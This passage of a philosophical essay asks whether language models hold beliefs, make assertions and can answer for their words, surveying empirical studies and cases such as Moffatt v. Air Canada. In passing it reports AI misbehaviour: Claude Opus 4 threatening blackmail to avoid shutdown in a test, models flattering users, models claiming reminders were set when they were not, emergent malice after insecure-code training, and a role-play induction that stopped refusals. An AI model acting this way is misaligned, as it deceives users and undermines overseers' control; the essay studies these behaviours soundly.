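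A well-known failure of this kind is the reversal curse, which Lukas Berglund and colleagues described in 2023. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. A person who knows that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother can usually answer both questions. But people can't always recall what they know in reverse either. Many who can recite the alphabet would struggle to say which letter comes before "q".

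People's beliefs can also be incoherent. In an experiment Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983, about 85% of participants thought a woman called Linda was more likely to be a bank teller *and* a feminist than to be a bank teller. We don't conclude that they had no beliefs about Linda. The problem for models is how inconsistent they are, and nobody has said how much inconsistency would rule out belief.

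For an interpretationist, the stability of a model's *behaviour* matters even more, because the model's goals and beliefs must together make sense of that behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. They suggest two possible replies. Each conversation may produce a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Or a model may have one lasting goal, such as pleasing the user, and its answers may vary because it doesn't always say what it believes.

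The idea of separate agents can explain why goals change between conversations, but not why a model gives conflicting answers to the same question within a single conversation. Lying could explain any inconsistency, so to appeal to it fairly, we would need independent evidence of what the model believed when it gave each answer. Probes have not yet reliably provided that evidence.

The interpretationist has a stronger case with agents that write software. They break a task into steps, run tests and change the plan when something fails, and it is natural to say that such an agent believes the fault is in a certain file. Goldstein and Levinstein see three complications. A user sets the agent's goals, each session normally starts from a blank slate, and training has given the model a patchwork of tendencies that depend heavily on the prompt. The first seems the least serious, since a plumber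 who fixes a tap at a customer's request still wants to fix it.

They also consider an objection based on the philosopher Grace Helton's argument that a belief has to be able to change in response to evidence. A model's weights normally stay the same after training, but the model can take in new information during a conversation, for example that a meeting has moved to Lyon, and plan accordingly. Losing this information later doesn't show that the model never believed it, because people forget things too.

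Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust internal representations, but they consider it an open question whether models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. They expect representationalists to get a clearer answer first, because researchers can inspect everything inside a network.

### Indifference to truth

In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that ChatGPT's output is "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense, and that it is a mistake to say ChatGPT lies or hallucinates. For Frankfurt, a liar pays attention to the truth because he wants to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Hicks and colleagues thought ChatGPT was at best like the bullshitter, because its designers built it to produce text that sounds like a person's, not to get things right.

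A system built to predict text may track the truth, because doing so helps it predict. Cappelen and Dever go further and hold that ChatGPT aims at truth. Post-training gives their claim some support. People who rate replies tend to prefer correct ones, and developers can automatically check answers to mathematics and coding problems and reward only those that pass.

But raters can only reward what seems true to them, and they also like flattery. Herrmann and Levinstein describe this kind of training as making models better at telling users what they want to hear. ChatGPT's praise for essays it had never retrieved fits that description. The aim a model acquires from post-training may therefore be closer to truth when it does mathematics, where a program checks the result, than when it judges an essay.

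The MASK study offers some evidence against complete indifference. Ren and colleagues asked models to choose between outcomes such as returning a lost wallet and falsifying a financial report. Models that more strongly preferred the honest outcomes also lied less in the scenarios, with a correlation of about −0.5 on the broader of two counts. Ren and colleagues also trained additions to two Llama-2 models that moved the models' activity towards the patterns produced by prompts for honest answers. Honesty rose by 6.6% in the smaller model and 13.1% in the larger, while adding an instruction to be honest raised it by 12.2% and 8.8% respectively.

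So something in these models affects how often they stick to their own neutral answers, but that isn't yet concern for the truth. For Frankfurt, the truth guides the liar's falsehoods but not the bullshitter's, so the best evidence would come from a model writing a false press statement. If the network still represented the real poverty rate and used it to choose a believable wrong figure, the model would resemble the liar. If the network had no such representation, Hicks and colleagues' description would fit better.

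### A view of the world, or of what people write

A sceptic can accept all of these results and still deny that a model has a view of its own. Researchers test truth probes on sentences that nearly everyone agrees about, because they need to know the right answers. The true sentences therefore also tend to be easy to verify online and accepted by scientists. Herrmann and Levinstein make this point as a warning about method, but a sceptic can also use it to argue that the state that marks "Paris is the capital of France" as true may really mark it as likely to appear in reliable texts.

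A language model's training text includes novels, advertisements and posts by people who think the Earth is flat. To predict a flat-earther's next word, the model needs to represent what that writer thinks. A scholar of Ptolemy can say where Ptolemy's system places the Sun without believing the system. Perhaps a model handles every subject this way, and its answer about Paris only reports what informed people write.

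Learning from text isn't enough to make a model's states merely states about texts. Most people who have never been to France also know its capital only from what others have said or written. The scholar's beliefs show in what she does when she isn't talking about Ptolemy, such as planning a journey or betting on an eclipse. A model's beliefs, if it has any, should be the states that stay the same whether it is writing for a flat-earther or for an encyclopedia, and that guide its actions when it has a practical task. Researchers could ask an agent to write a flat-earther's blog post and then to plan a flight from Sydney to Santiago. If one state represented the Earth as round during both tasks and determined the route, the sceptic would have much less reason to call it a state about texts. Whether that belief would belong to the network or to the character it presents is a separate question.

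## Whether the outputs count as assertions

A man selling a car says that it has never been in an accident. He knows this is false, but he has still asserted it, and the buyer can hold him to it. A court interpreter who says "I did not take the money" for a defendant hasn't asserted it, even though she may believe him, and a lawyer who doubts the claim has to question the defendant. So believing a claim is neither necessary nor sufficient for asserting it, and saying it in meaningful words isn't sufficient either.

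The philosopher Robert Brandom argued in *Making It Explicit* (1994) that to assert something is to take on a commitment. The speaker has to defend the claim if someone reasonably challenges it, or else withdraw it. The speaker also licenses other people to rely on it. Suppose a woman tells her friend that a museum is open on Mondays, and he tells his sister. If his sister doubts the claim, he can say who told him, and the woman then has to justify it.

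The computational linguist David Schlangen thinks this chain breaks when the claim comes from a chatbot. The brother can say "ChatGPT told me", but then nobody has to justify anything, and he is responsible for a claim he never checked. Schlangen (2025) states the underlying principle in the slides of a keynote lecture, *Meaningful Interaction with Unreal Speakers?*: "If it cannot have consequences when broken, it's not a commitment."

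For Brandom, a commitment is a social status that exists because members of a community treat one another as having it. People already treat chatbots in some of these ways, asking them for reasons and complaining about their mistakes. But something about the speaker has to matter too, because people could also decide to treat a statue as committed to the words carved on its base. At the very least, a committed speaker should be able to defend a claim and withdraw it when it turns out to be false, and researchers have tested whether models can do this.

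### What models do when someone objects

Williams and Bayne wrote in *Chatting with Bots* that advanced chatbots defend, explain and retract their claims to an impressive degree, though far from perfectly. Later experiments have had more mixed results.

*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) studied whether models take back wrong answers they have just given. They can, but they do so infrequently. Probes suggested that a model tends to let a wrong answer stand when it internally represents the answer as correct. When the researchers changed that internal state, the rate of retraction changed too. Raters reward apologetic replies, so a retraction might have been just a learned formula. If the result holds up, retraction depends partly on something like the model's view of the facts, though probes for truth have often failed on unfamiliar examples.

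Users can get a retraction much more easily by objecting. In 2023 Philippe Laban and colleagues asked ten models questions with known answers, then challenged their replies with prompts such as "Are you sure?". The models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by 17%. In a 2025 study of mathematical and medical questions by Aaron Fanous and colleagues, three assistants changed their answers after objections in 58% of cases. About three quarters of these changes corrected a wrong answer, but in 15% of all cases a model gave up a right answer for a wrong one. Developers have since replaced all of these models, and newer ones may change their answers less often.

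Models also have trouble keeping track of a conversation after making a mistake in it. In another 2025 study, Laban and colleagues gave models a task in pieces over several messages instead of all at once, and performance dropped by an average of 39%. The models tended to guess at a solution early and keep relying on it even when later messages made it unsuitable.

The models in these studies often backed down when a user objected without giving a reason, and often left a mistake uncorrected when nobody objected. A speaker who took her commitments seriously would stand by a claim until she had a reason to drop it, and would correct her mistakes without being prompted. If the woman took back her claim about the museum as soon as someone looked doubtful, her friend shouldn't have relied on it.

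A retraction often comes with an apology. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D’Cruz (2025) argue that chatbots can offer only rote apologies because they aren't the kind of moral agent that a real apology requires. Even if this is right, a rote apology may be enough to withdraw a claim. Readers can accept a newspaper's correction without knowing whether anyone at the paper feels sorry.

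### Promises that nothing can keep

Promises are a stricter test than assertions because the speaker has to do something later. A chatbot that runs only when someone writes to it can't send a reminder the next day. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied how often models promise such things anyway. The researchers wrote or collected 293 requests, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning", and gave them to four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters.

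When the models had no tools and no information about their situation, 45.9% of their replies failed. In 37.2% of replies the model promised something it had no way of doing, and in another 8.7% it claimed to have done something it hadn't, as in "Done! I've set a reminder". OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol sorted the replies, including its own, and it sometimes counted a reply as a failure when human annotators did not. Correcting for these false alarms still leaves a failure rate of at least 31.5%. GPT-6.1 Sol classified only 4.4% of its own replies as failures, because it usually said that it couldn't do what the user wanted.

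Tang and colleagues then added a short paragraph telling the models that they ran only when the user sent a message and couldn't remember past conversations. The failure rate of the four open models fell to 25.0%. So some of the empty promises came from a lack of information, as when someone promises to phone without knowing that her line is dead. But a similar paragraph didn't change the failure rate when the models had a scheduling tool. In some replies, the model promised a reminder but never used the tool to set one.

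An empty promise may still be a promise. If a woman promises to call but her phone line is dead, she has still promised, and her friend can complain when she doesn't call. When a chatbot makes an empty promise, there seems to be no one who has let the user down. If the user complains in a new conversation the next day, a model without memory has no record of the promise. It can apologise, but it would apologise just as readily for a promise the user had made up.

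### What would count as a sanction

Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that an asserter must produce outputs whose function is to describe how things are, and that the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it. On their account, a model could defend and withdraw its claims perfectly and still not be an asserter.

Base models fail the first requirement because their outputs' only function is to be probable continuations. If someone bad at geography wrote the text so far, "Lyon" may be what a base model should produce. Models that developers have tuned for correctness, or for agreement with a reliable source, may meet the requirement. The same sentence could therefore be a description when a tuned model produces it but not when a base model does. Similarly, "The museum is open on Mondays" makes a claim in a guidebook but not in a grammar exercise.

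Butlin and Viebahn think that even the tuned models fail the second requirement. Williams and Bayne divide their account of sanctions into three conditions:

- The people who deal with the speaker keep track of how credible it is.
- The speaker is sensitive to this.
- Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Users can keep track of how reliable a chatbot is. Some chatbots may also meet the second condition, because people's ratings of their replies shape how they behave. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that current models have interests, and without interests, losing credibility can't be bad for them. They suggest that having interests probably requires being conscious or caring about something.

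To show that the first two conditions aren't enough, they imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. It records the complaints and, after enough of them, cleans and recalibrates itself. But it would be odd to say that anyone has punished it, or that it asserts that the room is at 20 degrees.

The example is convincing, but it doesn't show that the thermometer fails to assert because it lacks interests. Williams and Bayne point out that it also can't explain or defend a reading, switch from stating to asking, or understand what it displays. They think that if we add these abilities one by one, it becomes less obvious that the thermometer asserts nothing. This seems a fair criticism of the example, but someone who already thinks that commitments need consequences will say that a thermometer with all these abilities still has nothing at stake.

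Several things that happen to models look a bit like sanctions. The most obvious is retraining, which gives false answers low scores and makes them less likely. Recalibrating the thermometer also makes future mistakes less likely. Engineers call the scores "reward" and "penalty", but they are numbers, and it is an open question whether a low number is bad for the network in any sense.

Developers can also withdraw a model. In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering. The withdrawal embarrassed OpenAI, but it would have been a sanction for the model only if the model had wanted to stay in use. Claude Opus 4 gave some behavioural evidence of such a preference when it threatened blackmail to avoid being shut down in a test Anthropic set in an invented company. But that was one contrived scenario, and nobody has shown that the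 prospect of withdrawal makes a model more careful about what it says.

Users can stop trusting a chatbot. Schlangen grants that this produces some semblance of accountability, because a model that gives bad replies may lose users or be retrained, but "only in aggregate". The person misled by a bad reply gets nothing from this. That matters because, as Löhr explains, when people speak, they make commitments to particular people. Someone who misinforms a friend owes that friend a correction, and being more accurate with strangers later doesn't meet that obligation.

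Requiring that a sanction be possible for every assertion would be too strict. A man who has been shot may name his killer and die a minute later. He has certainly asserted something, though nobody can now sanction him if he lied. Butlin and Viebahn can accept this because they require only that the speaker be *capable* of being sanctioned, and he was capable of it all his life. But the case suggests that sanctions matter because they explain how people become trustworthy speakers. If so, it would be reasonable to count a model that had become equally trustworthy in some other way as an asserter too.

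### Respect and agency

Walking away from someone who is mid-sentence is rude and calls for an explanation, but nobody thinks a user wrongs a chatbot by closing the tab mid-reply. Almotahari (2025) builds an argument on this difference in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*.

Almotahari starts from Grice's idea that conversation is a cooperative activity. A cooperative speaker has what he calls discursive respect, a disposition to take the other person's aim in the conversation into account and act accordingly. If someone wants to know when the museum opens, a cooperative speaker tries to tell them something true and relevant. When one party to a joint activity that depends on cooperation has this respect for the other, fairness requires the other to return it. But we owe language models no such respect, since we can close the tab on one without being unfair to it. Almotahari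 infers that they have none for us, so they aren't cooperative speakers. He also holds that asserting requires the ability to pass on knowledge as cooperative speakers do, and concludes that current models can't assert anything.

One might reply that models make "quasi-assertions" instead, which pass on information just as well without the attitudes that people have. Almotahari answers that if quasi-assertion depends on cooperation, his argument applies to it too. If it doesn't, it is a different way of passing on knowledge, perhaps like that of a reliable clock or an animal's alarm call.

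The weak point is the inference from what we owe models to what they are like. Almotahari defines discursive respect as a disposition to weigh someone's aim and act on it. A model that keeps track of what a user is trying to find out, and chooses its words accordingly, might have that disposition even if nothing we did could hurt it. We would then owe it nothing because it couldn't be harmed, even though it cooperated. Almotahari himself suggests that models aren't owed respect because they can't suffer the kind of harm that disrespect causes, such as being made to feel small. But it isn't obvious why a model would have to be vulnerable to rudeness to be helpful.

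The judgment about the closed tab also depends on what people already think about chatbots. Someone who believed a chatbot had a mind might well hesitate to close the tab. Almotahari compares people who feel they should be polite to chatbots to players who feel uncomfortable about hurting a virtual dog, but that comparison assumes that a chatbot, like the virtual dog, has no mind.

His conclusion is also narrower than it sounds, because he uses "assertion" as a technical term for a way of passing on knowledge that we see most clearly when cooperative speakers communicate successfully. In this sense, very young children don't assert things either, though he accepts that they do in the everyday sense.

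In *Large Language Models, Agency, and Why Speech Acts are Beyond Them (For Now)*, Reto Gubelmann (2024) argues that chatbots can't perform speech acts because speaking is a form of action. Acting requires intentions, he says, and only autonomous organisms have them, whereas a language model is a mechanism that others have set up for their own ends. If he is right, how well a model defends its claims makes no difference, since a defence is also a speech act. But his argument depends on the claim that only autonomous organisms have intentions. The evidence that some models plan words in advance doesn't refute that claim, because Gubelmann can deny that such planning amounts to intention. The "for now" in his title leaves open the possibility of artificial agents that could speak.

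### Whose word was it at Air Canada?

If a chatbot can't answer for its words, perhaps someone else can. Philip Nickel proposed in 2013 that artificial speech is like the speech of a child on an errand. When a father sends his daughter to the shop for flour, she speaks, but the request is his and he is responsible for it. On this view, a chatbot is a proxy, and the person or company that uses it makes the assertions.

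A Canadian small claims case illustrates this. In November 2022, after his grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the chatbot's reply, customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied after his trip. The airline refused because its actual policy, on a page linked in the reply, didn't allow claims after travel.

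In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site. It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

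The ruling didn't depend on how the chatbot worked. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about that, and the chatbot may not have been a language model. The result would have been the same if an employee had typed the wrong policy onto a web page. So the case provides little evidence about whether chatbots can assert things, but it shows that a community can hold somebody to a machine's words, and act on complaints about them, without settling that question.

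It is less clear that Air Canada *asserted* what the chatbot told Moffatt. The airline had published the opposite on its own page, and a company can be liable for harm that involves no speech, such as an injury from a tile that falls off its roof. Misrepresentation is different, though, because it harms someone by telling him something false. Perhaps it is best to say that Air Canada, by using the chatbot to inform customers about its fares, vouched in advance for whatever it told them.

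Mitchell Green and Jan Michel describe a similar arrangement, in which a police department lets an AI system issue fines and implicitly endorses what it issues. Williams and Bayne object that such arrangements cover only a few chatbots. When someone asks ChatGPT about a museum, no person or company has decided what it should say or endorsed its answer. OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and a Georgia court gave weight to such warnings in 2025 when it decided a defamation suit brought by the radio host Mark Walters. ChatGPT had told a journalist that Walters was accused of embezzling money. Although the airline had been held to its chatbot's words, the court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist could not reasonably have taken the output as a statement of fact.

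Butlin and Viebahn raise a deeper problem for the proxy view. Some proxies only pass on words, like someone who reads out another person's script. If chatbots are proxies in this sense, so are talking clocks, and the view leaves out everything that makes chatbots seem more like speakers than clocks do. Other proxies have some freedom to decide what to say, like a press officer who answers unexpected questions on a minister's behalf. But a press officer makes assertions of her own about what the minister thinks, and we can blame her if she gets it wrong. A chatbot that was a proxy in this sense would have to meet the same requirements for assertion that the proxy view was supposed to avoid.

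### Somewhere between a calculator and a speaker

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, avoids these problems by adopting the make-believe view, on which chatbots assert things only in the fiction. According to Williams and Bayne, Mallory sees no deep difference between chatbots and calculators when it comes to speech acts, except that chatbots are better props. Williams and Bayne reply that a language model is closer to being a linguistic agent than a calculator is, "not just in appearance, but in substance".

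On the commitment account, the difference might be in how each can respond to a challenge. If someone challenges a calculator's answer of 95, it can only show 95 again. A model can offer reasons, take the number back, and use the correction in what it says next, though it does these things unreliably.

Williams and Bayne conclude that chatbots are *proto-asserters*. They illustrate the idea with a toddler who answers "What did you do today?" with "Zoo!" It isn't clear whether she has asserted that she went to the zoo, because she only partly understands what she says and has a limited grasp of other people's minds. Nobody would hold her to her word as they would an adult. But she isn't just making noise, and it would be arbitrary to pick a day on which she becomes able to assert things. They compare her to a child who can take a few unsteady steps but isn't quite a walker yet.

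They think chatbots also have some features of an asserter, or have them to some degree, though not the same ones as a toddler. A chatbot probably knows the norms of assertion much better than a toddler does. It may also have internal states that work a little like intentions. In 2023 Eric Todd and colleagues found patterns of activity that stand for a task, such as naming a country's capital or translating into Spanish. Adding such a pattern to a network's activity could make it carry out the task on new text.

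Williams and Bayne respond similarly to language models' failure to meet Butlin and Viebahn's third condition. They argue that losing credibility isn't bad for a toddler in any robust sense either, but we correct her and she learns from it.

Green and Michel deny that a speech act can be partial. They say that promising and betting aren't matters of degree. This is plausible for a bet, since the loser either owes the money or doesn't. But people can expect more or less of a speaker. Parents may believe a four-year-old who says that her brother is crying, but check when she says that he broke the vase. Comparing chatbots to young children is a more serious problem, because parents take responsibility for what a child says and expect her to take it over one day. A general-purpose chatbot has no one in that role, and nobody has a clear idea of what it would mean for the chatbot to take over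 the responsibility.

Leighton thinks we shouldn't look for a single verdict. He holds that a claim is about the world if people are entitled to treat it that way, which requires a practice in which they can challenge the claim, check it against the facts and withdraw it if it fails. A model's users can do much of this. A user who looks up the museum's opening hours and finds that the chatbot was wrong has corrected the claim as part of this practice, whether or not the model accepts any responsibility. Whether the model has also asserted something depends on what we require of an asserter.

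Marsili, in *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, takes a similar view, arguing that machine utterances satisfy different conceptions of assertion to different degrees. The philosopher John MacFarlane distinguished four kinds of account, which would treat current assistants roughly as follows:

| Kind of account | What asserting involves | How current assistants do |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes | Expressing a belief, or intending to affect what the hearer believes | Undecided, because the evidence about beliefs and intentions is incomplete |
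| Common ground | Proposing to add a claim to what everyone in the conversation takes for granted | Fairly well, if it is enough that their later replies build on the claim |
| Rules | Being subject to a rule, such as "assert only what you know" | Training pushes them towards the rule, but it is disputed whether the rule applies to them |
| Commitment | Having to defend or withdraw the claim and to answer for it | They defend and withdraw claims unreliably, and nobody has shown that they can answer for them |

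Cappelen and Dever suggest in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) that theories of assertion are too closely modelled on people, and that philosophers should look for a more abstract notion that also fits machines. Williams and Bayne reply that such a theory would first have to prove better than the existing ones, and that Cappelen and Dever don't supply one. A more abstract notion also risks changing the subject. We could define "assertion" so that it no longer involved answering for what is said, but people would still need to know whom to blame for a false claim.

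Leighton is right that the accounts serve different purposes. The common-ground account, on which a model can assert things, may be all we need to explain why a conversation with a chatbot makes sense from one reply to the next. But someone deciding whether to act on a chatbot's claim about his medicine needs the commitment account, because he needs to know whether anyone takes responsibility for the claim. Unless a company has vouched for the chatbot, as Air Canada in effect had, he should treat its answer as a lead to check rather than as somebody's word.

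## Which thing would be the speaker

Anna and Ben open the same chatbot at the same moment. Anna asks whether Vikings wore horned helmets and gets the answer yes. Ben asks in slightly different words and gets the correct answer, no. The same network produced both answers, which raises the question of whether anyone has contradicted themselves.

If a woman had given Anna one answer and Ben the other, she would have contradicted herself or lied to one of them, but two museum guides could have given those answers without either contradicting herself. To decide which case the chatbot is more like, we need to know what the speaker would be. The same problem arises when we look for beliefs, intentions and commitments. Even if we found all three, we wouldn't have found a speaker if the network had the beliefs, a fictional character made the promises and a company had to keep them.

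### Five candidates

| Candidate | How many are there in the two chats? | What makes it the same one tomorrow? | Has it contradicted itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained weights | One | The same numbers, on any machine | Yes |
| A run on a machine | Depends on which machines handle the chats | The same hardware, still running the network | Only if one machine handled both chats |
| A conversation | Two | Each reply builds on the same chat history | No |
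| The character | One, or one per chat | The same traits and values | Only if both chats share one character |
| The whole product, with its memory and tools | One, or one per account | The company still runs it, or still keeps the account's memory | Only if both accounts share one product |

The weights are like the text of a novel, which remains one novel however many copies exist. When people say "ChatGPT told me", they are usually naming the product, which can outlast any particular network. But Anna's ChatGPT may have notes from her earlier chats that Ben's doesn't, so one could also argue that each account has its own speaker.

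A run on a machine is the easiest candidate to rule out. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, explain that one chip can process many conversations at once, while successive messages in a single conversation may go to data centres in New York, Texas and California. If the run were the speaker, whether the chatbot had contradicted itself would depend on which data centre handled each message, which neither Anna nor Ben could notice.

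### Chalmers on conversations

The philosopher David Chalmers has received hundreds of emails from people who think that a new being, which they often name, has emerged from their long conversations with a chatbot. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), he argues that these people are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation, rather than to an abstract model or a piece of hardware.

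He says that this entity has *quasi-beliefs*, meaning that its behaviour can be interpreted as if it had beliefs. According to *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), a blog post that quotes the paper at length, he admits that it takes little to have quasi-beliefs, since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has some about the size of the apartment. The term lets him ask which thing has them without assuming that it has a mind or deciding whether they are real beliefs.

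Chalmers wants a candidate that takes in the user's messages and produces the replies, lasts through the conversation, is reasonably coherent, has the quasi-beliefs it appears to have, and forms a single system. Beckmann and Butlin report that he rejects the weights because they are abstract and don't change during a conversation, and because the model's behaviour varies too much from one conversation to another. A better candidate is the network as it runs on one conversation, regardless of which machines it runs on. Similarly, an online shopping cart remains the same cart even if different servers handle each click.

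However, companies sometimes switch networks in the middle of a conversation, for example to a slower one for a hard question. Chalmers thinks the user is still talking to the same thing, so he settles on what he calls a *thread*, a series of runs, each receiving the conversation history from the one before. Anna and Ben are talking to two threads with opposite quasi-beliefs about Vikings, and neither thread has contradicted itself.

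Beckmann and Butlin think that switching networks brings in a new mind. While a network writes, it stores numbers for every token so far. A different network can't use them, so it has to process the transcript from the beginning. Suppose the switch comes just after Claude has written "His hunger", when it already plans to end the line with "rabbit". The new network receives the two words but not the plan, and may end the line with "habit" instead.

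This is a good argument about intentions, but it is less convincing about commitments. If the first network told Anna that Vikings wore horned helmets, the second can still withdraw the claim, because it is in the transcript. In this respect a thread is more like an office than a person, since a new official can withdraw a letter that her predecessor signed.

Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, denies that any speaker lasts, even within one conversation. He thinks that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of the process to the next, and that this is not enough to make the steps a single speaker. If he is right, nothing lasts long enough to utter a whole sentence, so nobody has told Anna anything.

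Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention provides much richer connections between steps. When Llama 3 70B produces the token after the first hundred, it can draw on 64,000 links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. The amount of information doesn't prove much by itself, because the same network can rebuild practically all of it from the transcript, and normally does when a conversation moves to another server. But the rebuilt information includes states like the plan to write "rabbit", which nobody could find by reading the transcript. So Birch seems to underestimate the connections between steps, though it remains open whether they are enough for a speaker.

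### The assistant as a part

We could start with the character who seems to be talking, rather than look for the speaker in the machinery. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) sets out the view that a chatbot plays a part, which a writer called Janus had already put forward in a 2022 online essay, *Simulators*. On this view, we can say that the character lies or wants something without saying that the network does. The network has produced one character who believes in horned helmets and another who doesn't, but it hasn't contradicted itself, just as Shakespeare doesn't when Othello and Iago disagree.

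They illustrate the view with the game of twenty questions. An honest human player thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. A chatbot may answer without choosing one, making each answer fit the earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well.

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang used a similar idea in 2026 to argue that chatbots aren't conscious. Toohey (2026) summarises the argument in *Ted Chiang argues an LLM chatbot is as conscious as Microsoft Word*. A model can write a conversation between Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan, and nobody thinks this creates two conscious people. Chiang argues that nothing fundamental changes if we replace them with "a helpful AI chatbot and a user" and let a human type the user's lines, and that the chatbot is as fictional as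 the Caesar in that conversation. *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Consciousness* replies that the candidate for consciousness is whatever produces the text, not the character.

The same reply can be made about speech. A novelist doesn't assert what her characters say, but she does tell a story, which is a speech act. So the network might be a speaker even if the assistant is fictional. But this doesn't help Anna much, because she wanted to know about Vikings, not to hear a story in which an assistant talks about them.

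Mallory also denies that there is an author. On his fictionalist account, a chatbot's words have no literal meaning, only a meaning within the users' game of make-believe.

Anna can still learn from the game, because people sometimes use such games to learn about the prop. Someone who says a town is on the arch of the Italian boot is pretending Italy is a boot, but she is also telling people where the town is. Mallory therefore compares relying on a chatbot to relying on a scientific instrument. On this view, the answers to Anna and Ben don't contradict each other as two statements would, but they are still a reason to distrust the chatbot, just as two different readings from one thermometer are a reason to distrust the thermometer.

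In *Fictionalism about Agentic AI*, Fisher extends the idea to systems that act, and holds that an AI agent is accountable only according to the fiction. But an agent that deletes a file really deletes it, whereas nobody loses any money when an actor steals a purse on stage. A fictionalist can say that a machine deleted the file, as a machine might shred a letter, but then the fiction doesn't help us identify what deleted it.

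### An actor with no life offstage

An actor who plays Hamlet has her own name and opinions. If a real fire breaks out during the play, she can step out of the part and warn the audience. The role-play account requires a similar performer who plays the assistant, and it isn't clear that there is one.

Some parts have an actor behind them. Beckmann and Butlin cite work by Berczi and Kim in which an assistant playing Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, still refused harmful requests. When the researchers induced the Voldemort character more deeply, it no longer refused. So in the ordinary case the assistant stands behind Voldemort much as an actor does behind Hamlet. But no further character with opinions of its own seems to stand behind the assistant. If a man had played one part since birth, and chose his friends and paid his bills in that part, we would consider it his own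 character.

A defender of the role-play account can reply that the man has only one character, while a network can still produce thousands. So it matters how far training has fixed the assistant's character, and researchers have begun to measure this.

### Characters inside the network

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. It then gave violent and anti-human answers to questions unrelated to code, while a version trained on secure code didn't. Later studies traced such changes to *persona vectors*, patterns of activity that correspond to traits such as malice or flattery. Adding the pattern for malice made a model behave badly in many situations, and subtracting it suppressed the behaviour. Beckmann and Butlin infer that the network already had the means to produce a malicious character, and that the training only made those means accessible.

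*The Assistant Axis* (Lu and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of characters. According to Beckmann and Butlin, the researchers had three open models answer questions in 275 roles, such as analyst and ghost, and recorded the average activity for each role. A few dimensions captured most of the differences between roles. Four were enough to account for 70% of the variation in Gemma 2 27B, eight in Qwen 3 32B and nineteen in Llama 3.3 70B. The most important dimension had roles like teacher and librarian at one end and roles like ghost and demon at the other, and it was very similar in all three models (correlations above 0.92). The ordinary assistant is at the same end as the teacher and librarian.

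The assistant can drift away from that end during a conversation. In one test, a user gradually got Qwen to focus on its own experience, and its replies began to include claims that it was conscious, like those of Chalmers's Aura. Meanwhile, its activity moved steadily away from the assistant's end. When the researchers limited how far the activity could move, the claims disappeared.

*The Assistant Axis* analysed 15,000 user messages to find out what causes such drift. Requests for technical explanations, instructions and edits kept the model close to the assistant. It drifted when users asked it to reflect on its own workings or write creatively in a particular voice, pressed it to describe its experience, or revealed that they were emotionally vulnerable. So Anna and Ben would probably both get the usual assistant if they only asked about helmets, but someone who had spent the evening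 telling the chatbot about a divorce might not.

Beckmann and Butlin also tested how a character lasts from one reply to the next. They took a conversation in which Qwen had become Aura and left the text unchanged, but altered the numbers that the network had stored for its own earlier words, pushing them about 15% towards the assistant. They asked "who are you?" ten times with and without this change. The answer was always a "ghost in the machine" without it and a "language model" with it. On twelve other questions, the change lowered the average score for Aura-like answers from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9. This preliminary result from one model suggests that the network's current character depends partly on a stored record of its past activity, and not just on the text of the conversation.

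A companion experiment complicates the idea that the character is the speaker. While Qwen processed the user's messages, its activity along that dimension was almost the same whether or not the researchers had held its replies close to the assistant. The dimension seemed to track the user at those points. Taken literally, this would mean that the character speaks but something else listens. Beckmann and Butlin prefer to say that the character remains present because the network is ready to return to it, much as a person is still patient when nothing is testing her patience.

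### Whose view of the Vikings?

Anna could have asked the chatbot to answer as a costume designer for Wagner's operas, who might well believe in horned helmets. Beckmann and Butlin cite a 2026 study by Sturgeon and colleagues in which models played historical figures convincingly while their internal representations of what is true stayed largely intact. If the same happened in Anna's case, the network would represent the claim about helmets as false in both chats, and the designer's answer would not be the assistant's own, just as Voldemort's threats are not.

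But deeper changes of character can affect these representations too. Sturgeon and colleagues found broader changes in models that training had made malicious. Another 2026 study, by Lampinen and colleagues, found that the pattern that marks claims as true or false can depend on the character. Then the network may have no single view of the Vikings that stays the same across characters, and the belief, if there is one, would belong to the network only while it has that character.

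This is one reason Beckmann and Butlin take characters seriously as candidates. They propose two ways of counting them. A new individual might begin whenever the character changes within a conversation, or one individual might be present wherever a given network produces the same character. On the second proposal, someone who lost her account and got the same model to produce Aura again would be talking to the same Aura as before. But it also means that Anna and Ben were talking to the same individual.

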